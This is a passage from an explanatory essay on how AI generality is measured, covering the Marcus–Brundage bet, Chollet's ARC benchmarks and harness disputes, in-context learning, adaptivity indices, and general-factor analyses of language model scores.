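The two men treated success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The AGI Society notes that Marcus referred to the list again in September 2026, when people declared that AGI had arrived. By then there was good evidence on some of the tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is relevant to the fourth task, though commercial video games are much longer and more varied. Astra also converted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into a form that a computer can check. This is an impressive example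 of the tenth task, but the task requires the ability to do this with any proof.

A more capable internal model at OpenAI had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, a proposed solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Whether this counts towards the ninth task depends partly on whether mathematics is a science under the bet, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. It also depends on whether different systems can share the credit. The AGI Society points out that what several systems can do between them is not evidence of what Astra can do.

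The other tasks depend more on judgement. Experts can check whether a legal brief invents cases, but they may disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer. For Brundage to win the bet, AI must succeed at eight of the ten tasks. Three are at the level of a major prize, so it must succeed at one or more of those, which hardly any human could do. The list therefore guards well against wrongly declaring that AI is general, but a machine could match an ordinary person at everything and still fall short.

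The list also omits physical work, although a similar bet that Marcus offered Musk in 2022 included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen as one of its five tasks. None of the ten tasks requires a system to take responsibility for something over several months. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI managed by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

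## Speed of learning as the criterion, 2019–2026

Only one of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's wager, picking up the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours, is mainly about learning. In 2019 Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is this kind of learning and that skill at a particular task is only its product. The tests developed from his argument now include unfamiliar video games.

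### Buying skill

Chollet described gaining skill through built-in knowledge or extra training data as "buying" it. To show how little intelligence a system needs when its skill comes from data, he described a program that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. The program resembles Block's table of conversations, but needs far fewer entries because a near match is good enough. Adding more situations improves its play but not its ability to handle anything really new.

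His real example was OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. A strong human player can often play well with a new character on the first attempt.

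Chollet ranked systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met:

| Generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing new | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks | A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen |
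| Extreme | Entirely new kinds of task | A human being |

Chollet thought that machine learning researchers had only ever aimed at local generalisation, and that even the most advanced systems of 2019 had arguably not reached broad generalisation. He did not want to add a further level covering every possible task. Like LeCun, he considered human intelligence specialised, but he still used it as the standard because human tasks are the only ones we know how to assess.

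### The parts of the definition

Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking three other quantities into account. The parts are:

- **Scope:** the tasks on which we compare systems, with a value for each.
- **Priors:** the share of a task's solution that the system already contains before it starts learning.
- **Experience:** the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. If a fast learner masters a task in ten lessons, another ninety lessons do not count against it.
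- **Generalisation difficulty:** the share of an adequate solution that is missing from the simplest program that handles the training examples.

The last of these is the least familiar. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be true, that rule fails, but a longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. Tasks like this are difficult because the simplest rule that fits the past examples is not good enough for new ones.

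Leaving out some averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. The first gets 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the second gets 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so on this task the first counts as twice as intelligent.

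Under Chollet's definition, a system gets almost no credit for a task it can already do, because it has nothing left to learn. Chollet wanted this result for chess programs, but it also applies to a system that starts out able to do nearly everything people want, which most of us would call general. His definition is best read as a measure of learning efficiency, and breadth of competence needs a separate measure.

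Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, has "never heard of measuring generalization". Chollet admitted that his own test did not measure generalization. In practice, he used new tasks that give everyone the same few examples and need only the knowledge that people are thought to be born with. That knowledge covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

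### An ARC puzzle

Chollet published a test alongside the definition, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets no instructions, has three attempts, and earns no marks for a partly correct answer.

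Here is a simplified version of one of the puzzles in Chollet's paper:

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Three red crosses, two blue squares, one green ring | One red cross |
| Second example | One red cross, four blue squares, two green rings | One blue square |
| Test | Two red crosses, one blue square, five yellow T-shapes | ? |

1. The solver sees only coloured cells, so it has to group neighbouring cells into shapes.
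2. The first example fits several rules, such as "copy the red shape", "copy the cross" and "copy the commonest shape".
3. The second example rules out the first two of these, since its output is neither red nor a cross.
4. In the test grid, the commonest shape is the yellow T. The solver draws one, on a grid just large enough to hold it.

Neither example contains a yellow T, so a program cannot find the answer by copying an earlier output. However, a program that had practised on thousands of similar puzzles might recognise the rule immediately, and its success would then be weak evidence of how efficiently it learns.

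Chollet thought that a machine that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Newell's mistaken hopes for chess. Nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted success at anything else, and he worried that the puzzles might overlap enough for a program to exploit. He also suggested a better format, in which the solver would keep asking for new examples and be scored on how much feedback it needed.

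### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

Progress was slow at first. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. Later in 2024, contest entrants reached 53.5%, partly by training a network further on each puzzle's examples during the test.

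In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, which Chollet's 2019 rules allowed. He wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown.

By then Chollet had co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests and calls the original test ARC-AGI-1. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have the same format but often combine several rules. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an original puzzle. In May 2025 o3 scored only 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

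The foundation believes that practice explains part of this progress. Its paper on the next version of the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), cites some evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying what colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had been trained on ARC data, though not how much this helped its score.

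A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. In 2019 Chollet had written that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will. ARC became such a task once models were good enough to write the puzzles. The test limits the examples within each puzzle but does not measure the training that came before, so a score of 95% can come from very efficient learning, a great deal of practice, or a mixture of the two.

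The contests are another reason for caution. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the latest ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built. If a program built for these puzzles can solve nine-tenths of them, solving them does not require a general system, just as solving geometric analogies did not require one in the 1960s. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related problems.

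### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is closer to the interactive format that Chollet suggested in 2019. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid, 110 of them private. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls or the object of the game. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games.

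One of the public games illustrates the four abilities the foundation wants to test. The player must first explore by trying the controls, and finds that one key turns a container and another makes it dip or pour paint. The player must then model the game by working out that the container's position determines where the paint goes, and set a goal by noticing that a small picture in the corner is a pattern to reproduce. Finally, the player must plan the turns and dips that will reproduce it. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did by its sixth move but never connected them with the picture, and scored zero.

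To find out how people learn the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

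The score is based on action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a machine needs with the number people need when they first meet the game. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median among those who completed it. The machine's score for the level is

(human baseline ÷ machine's moves)².

A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. It gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, because the first is only an introduction. A made-up game with five levels might go like this:

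| Level | Human baseline | Machine's moves | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0% | 5 |

The machine's weighted average is 32%, although it completed four of the five levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public games under the same formula.

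The score counts only moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore do any amount of internal computation between moves without losing marks. The foundation chose moves because they are easy to compare between people and machines, and because a player who tries things blindly uses many of them. Counting moves also comes close to measuring what Chollet calls experience during the game, but it leaves out whatever the player learned beforehand.

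### From under 1% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that they often mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout. They could also win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of one game on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

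The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores from September onwards depend on a newer harness, so part of the jump comes from a change in how the foundation tests models. The table also shows that ARC-AGI-2 scores were a poor predictor of ARC-AGI-3 scores in July, when GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 were two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 22 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

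ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the newer harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because they thought even a machine that could finish the games would need to explore much more than a person. This was true of programs that search by brute force, but once the best language models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people.

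Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. They described each game in a compact shorthand that Astra had devised, recording for example that it should extend one coloured mechanism to length 3 and then retract another to length 2. These notes amounted to a working model of the rules, whereas Opus 4.7 had observed the effects of its moves without forming a usable picture of the game.

Astra was less cost-efficient. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. Chollet's paper mentions computing costs and energy as other possible measures of efficiency, and a ranking based on those could look very different.

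A more serious worry is that Astra may have practised on similar games. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge argues that developers always beat such benchmarks by creating large collections of similar tasks, which defeats the purpose of a test of novelty. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games harder than the public ones and different in how they work, so practice on the public games should have helped less than it did with ARC-AGI-2. Some benefit from practice is also compatible with general ability, since a person who has played hundreds of video games learns a new one faster. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn new games of this kind from very few moves, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently it acquired that ability.

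### One model, two scores

The foundation published Astra's 99.9% as one of two headline scores. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8%. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model was left with a record of its moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of what came before. On the public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

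The foundation replied that it used the same set-up for every model to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it had added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's scores depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers asked for:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
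|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra could evidently work out the games without thinking for long about each move, if it kept track of what it had already learned. Preserved reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the adapter helped enormously even at the "none" setting, where there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction presumably accounts for much of the improvement there. The score in the second row may be low because a model that does some of its thinking privately writes less in its visible notes, which are all that the Standard harness keeps.

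The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is misleading in crediting the harness with the higher score. The harness contains no information about the games, so it could not have given Astra the rules of 55 games that the foundation had kept private. The human testers also remembered their earlier thoughts, and a person who forgot them after each move would probably do badly too.

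Other harnesses are weaker tests of the model itself. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that suited only some games, so the researchers deserve part of the credit. Astra could write and run code in another set-up, and built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such help.

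The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can learn as people use it. The Standard score measures a narrower but still useful ability, deciding what to write down when notes are the model's only memory. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to do this. But giving every model the same interface is not completely fair if some were trained to rely on memory that the interface removes. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November also came from a run with the adapter. A ranking of models by how efficiently they learn new games could therefore change with what the harness lets them remember.

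### Whether the criterion can ever be met

While OpenAI's president was calling Astra AGI, the foundation said it was not making that claim. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a fixed format, consistent rules and definite goals, while much of life has none of these. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but not proof, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. This caution is reasonable, because someone can learn a 20-minute puzzle game quickly and still be slow to learn a job.

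One of the game designers, Lukas Donkers, thought the test was more informative when machines failed it. He said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that you could be "very confident that we don't have AGI" as long as the test remained unsolved. The harness dispute weakens this claim, since a model can fail because it cannot remember its own reasoning. The human average of 48% also weakens it, because nobody thinks the testers who did badly lack general intelligence.

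The foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they can. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and this standard as "definitionally a moving target" that calls for new tests as machines improve. One objection is that no machine can ever meet the criterion if each test it passes leads only to another.

The foundation can reply that it has changed its tests but kept its criterion. It can also claim, with some justification, to have learned from the changes. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used roughly that standard to distinguish productive revisions from evasive ones. The foundation's designers reported that their prediction about action efficiency was wrong. Chollet had also proposed a stopping point in December 2024, writing that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

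This answers the objection in principle, but it is difficult to apply. Failing to find such tasks doesn't prove that they are impossible to create, and somebody has to decide how long to look. The search also covers only machines' weaknesses, not people's. If a machine learned almost everything faster than people but had one odd weakness, designers could base a benchmark on that weakness. People would also fail a benchmark designed around their own weaknesses. Under a literal reading of the foundation's definition, the machine would not be general, although it might be more versatile than any person. A less demanding version would require machines to match people on nearly all new tasks drawn from a range that the designers had specified in advance.

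The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve further. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", but inventing something important is very hard for most people. A test of innovation would probably have to compare machines with exceptional people or whole research teams, and a machine that learns as efficiently as a typical adult could fail it.

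## Language models and breadth from a single training task, 2020–2026

AlphaZero used one learning method for three board games, but each finished network could play only one of them. Developers first train a language model on a single task, predicting the next piece of text, yet the finished network can translate, write programs, explain a contract and do thousands of other things. Language models are broader than any earlier kind of program, even though defining a narrow system as one competent only at the task it was trained to do would suggest that they are extremely narrow.

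### How predicting text can teach other skills

During training, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 1% gives a penalty of 6.6 bits, and a probability of 90% gives 0.15 bits. Anything that helps the network predict text lowers the total penalty, whatever subject it belongs to.

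Grammar and common phrases are enough to predict many words, but not the words missing from the ends of these passages:

1. "Each box holds twelve eggs. Maya bought three boxes and dropped one on the way home, smashing every egg in it, so the number of unbroken eggs was …"
2. "Ana lives in Lisbon. To reach the Spanish border as quickly as possible, she should drive …"
3. "Tom left his chocolate in the drawer. While he was out, his sister moved it to the fridge. When he came home wanting chocolate, he went straight to the …"

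Getting the first answer, 24, takes a subtraction and a multiplication. The second requires knowing that Spain lies east of Lisbon. In the third, a network that tracked only the chocolate would predict "fridge". To predict "drawer", it has to separate where the chocolate is from where Tom believes it is. All three are examples of the same training task, but no single method solves them all. A network that does well on many such passages has either acquired several abilities or memorized the answers. The third passage resembles a well-known psychological test for children, so success on a less familiar story would be better evidence of ability.

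Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser that predicting words is special because it demands considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He doesn't think this is true of people, since brain damage can leave a person without language but still able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He sees no clear separation between language and reasoning in language models.

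The three passages support this view, but they also suggest that a network learns little about things people seldom write down, such as how firmly to grip an egg. This is because training rewards knowledge only as far as it helps the network predict text.

### Learning from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, showed that a language model can also pick up a task from the text a user gives it. The paper calls this in-context learning. If a user types "cold: hot, early: late, full:", a model of this kind will probably continue with "empty". If the user types "cold: froid, early: tôt, full:", the same model will probably continue with "plein". Its parameters are the same for both requests, so the examples alone determine whether it gives opposites or French translations. It keeps nothing from the examples once the text is gone.

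The researchers tested GPT-3 with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100. They also compared models of different sizes on 42 benchmarks. Scores rose with model size even without examples, but they rose faster when the models were given some. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 beat the best specially trained models on some tasks despite seeing far fewer examples of the task.

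A model may use the examples in its prompt only to identify which familiar task the user wants, without learning anything new from them. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels and found that this barely reduced their scores on classification tasks, so the models can hardly have been learning those tasks from the labels. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that a favourable film review counted as negative. Small models ignored the reversal, but the largest could follow it, even though it contradicted what they had learned in training. In-context learning therefore seems to include both recognising a known task and, in large models, learning a new rule.

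GPT-3 worked only with text. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) described DeepMind's Gato, a network that used one set of weights (the parameters that training adjusts) for 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, images, button presses and the forces at the arm's joints into tokens and put them in a single sequence. Gato learned to predict the tokens for its own outputs, and the context determined whether the next one should be a word, a button press or an arm movement.

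DeepMind's 2015 Atari learner needed a separate network for each game. Gato removed this limitation by using one network for all 604 of its tasks. Its breadth came from training data that DeepMind had collected for each task, while GPT-3's did not depend on a list of intended tasks.

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. Agents of late 2026 read text and images, use other software, and write and run their own programs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested whether agents can rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, while working without help for weeks at a time. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best model had scored 56% by July.

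Companies now also train models by trial and error on programming, office work and other tasks, so prediction is no longer the only source of this breadth. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes heavy investment in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Because developers deliberately add many of their abilities, current agents resemble Gato as well as GPT-3.

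### Training on everything

Language models may be able to do so much only because developers have trained them on nearly everything, in which case they would fail at anything really new. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution if it resembles the training data. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Sloan (2026) distinguishes the "immediate" generality of large models from the "eventual" generality of a diligent person, who can work out an unfamiliar kind of puzzle in a few minutes. Sloan still considers the models general.

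Coverage and generalisation are hard to separate in practice. Suppose the training data include 1,000 topics, 100 forms of writing and 50 languages. These combine in 5 million ways, and the data can contain only some of them. A model that writes a limerick in Welsh about pension law has probably never seen one. Writing one takes more than recall, but less than mastering an unfamiliar subject. Much human work is new only in how it combines familiar elements, so a system could be very useful without generalising much further.

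The evidence on whether models can handle more demanding kinds of novelty is mixed. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the best ones can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. But Epoch AI tested whether models improve with experience by having them play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and by July 2026 it had seen little sign that they do. Learning a rule within one game and improving over many games may be different abilities.

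A task that no company has trained its models on would make a better test. But as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell which tasks qualify. Tasks that top models fail also attract more attention, so published failures are a biased sample.

### Who does the adapting

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, turns the objection about coverage into a new definition of narrowness. Kriuk accepts that large models cover an enormous range of tasks, but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". On this definition, a system is narrow, however many tasks it can do, if a person has to intervene whenever changed circumstances require it to behave differently. Foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) are therefore "(mostly) narrow", because people adapt them by writing prompts, training them further or choosing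 documents for them to use.

Kriuk proposes an adaptivity index to measure this:

α = (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings that people must choose to make the system work on a new task, h_max is the number that a hand-tuned specialist system needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. Suppose the specialist needs 50 settings, while another system needs 5 and performs 95% as well. The second system's index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needs no settings but performs half as well as the specialist scores 0.5. Kriuk admits that the index is crude, and it is particularly hard to apply to language models, because a long prompt could count as one setting or as a hundred.

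One reply is that a language model does some of the adapting itself. In the example with "froid" and "tôt", the user supplies two pairs of words and the model infers that they are translations. Kriuk lists in-context learning among the ways an adaptive system can reconfigure itself, but elsewhere treats prompting as adaptation by a human. Counting every prompt as outside intervention would also make people count as narrow. A translator who switches to French at a client's request is responding to someone else without being re-engineered.

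Giving a system a task is different from altering the system so that it can do the task. An agent adapts itself within a task when it reads its instructions, tries something, sees an error message and changes its approach. Kriuk's criticism is much stronger over longer periods. If an agent makes the same mistake every week, somebody usually has to rewrite its instructions, improve its stored notes or retrain the model.

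Kriuk also wants a system to be able to change its own structure, and objects that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This seems too strict, since an agent can write and run a program that builds a decision tree, and people use the same kind of brain for very different tasks.

### A general factor in model scores

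Other researchers have looked for generality in the pattern of language models' test scores. Psychologists calculate the g factor from people's scores on many mental tests, and the same calculation works with scores from a group of language models.

The researchers begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to the same average and spread, then calculate how closely each pair of tests goes together. This is their correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if there is no such relationship. Next, they look for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between models. The result is called the first principal component, and if all its weights are positive it serves as a general factor. With k tests that all have the same positive correlation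 r with one another, it explains

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

of the variance. Three tests with correlations of 0.7 give 2.4 ÷ 3, or 80%, while three unrelated tests give only 33%. Factor analysis, a related method, tries to separate what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors instead of one and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at prediction, so skill at what users want had begun to diverge from skill at the original training task. However, the study covered only 29 models, and the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly.

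Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public collection and removed those that were too similar, which left 591. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Beneath the general factor, they found only one narrower ability, which combined reading with specialised knowledge, rather than the four they had expected. Mathematics was the best single predictor of a model's general score.

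More recent analyses that also found a large general factor include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness".

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together, 33% by the largest |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
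| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by a general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by a general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half by a general factor |

In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlate with one another, so a general factor could also explain them. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement as a sign that researchers have not yet met the conditions for this kind of analysis, including a wide enough range of tests. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests were fairly similar and that none measured spatial ability, which may have inflated the general factor.

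Release dates can also inflate the general factor. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. When Krakauer removed the improvement that a model's release date would predict, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer also suggests that models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 and 2025. The second group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence.

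A strong factor across models need not come from a single ability within each model. Suppose three companies' models score 30, 60 and 90 in mathematics, and each model gets the same score in programming and in reading charts. One factor explains all the variance. But each company might have taught the three skills separately, with different data and staff, so that progress in one did not improve the others. The scores would then rise together because richer companies spend more on all three.

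Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves performance on unrelated tasks. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The article's evidence for the contingent explanation is a small second component, which is high for models that are good at acting as agents but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The article calls this component "Claudiness" because the description fits Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The component was only borderline significant, so it does not establish which explanation is correct. A more direct test would be to train a model on one skill and measure whether others improve.

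If the contingent explanation is right, models can still become more general, but developers will have to pay for each ability separately.

A general factor is also weak evidence of how capable any particular model is. Ilić and Gignac point out that among people it appears at every level of ability, so a group of incompetent models could have a strong general factor. Factor analysis can't detect anything that all models do equally well, because it uses only the differences between them. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned achievement.

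### Uneven profiles

A strong general factor can coexist with an uneven profile, in which models are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Rescaling the test scores removes information about how hard each test is for models compared with people. Even if every model is much better at algebra than at counting objects in a picture, the models can still rank in the same order on both tests.

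*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, provides the best recent evidence of unevenness. It was published in November, the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Of its 544 questions, 58% include an image. One question involves counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another involves naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

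The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or image layout. The researchers chose questions that were easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model's failure seem absurd. They kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

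They then gave 18 models six tries at every question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model given four tries at each question in a family would get all 16 answers right. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
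| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Small error rates compound here, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

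Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the top models get at least one answer right in nearly every family. This is a generous standard, since one success in 16 tries is enough. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few errors. A model that consistently fails one variant may well lack something that variant requires.

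Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and miscounting objects. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for complete families rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. One likely reason is that people rarely write down what anyone can see, so text gives models little practice at visual perception.

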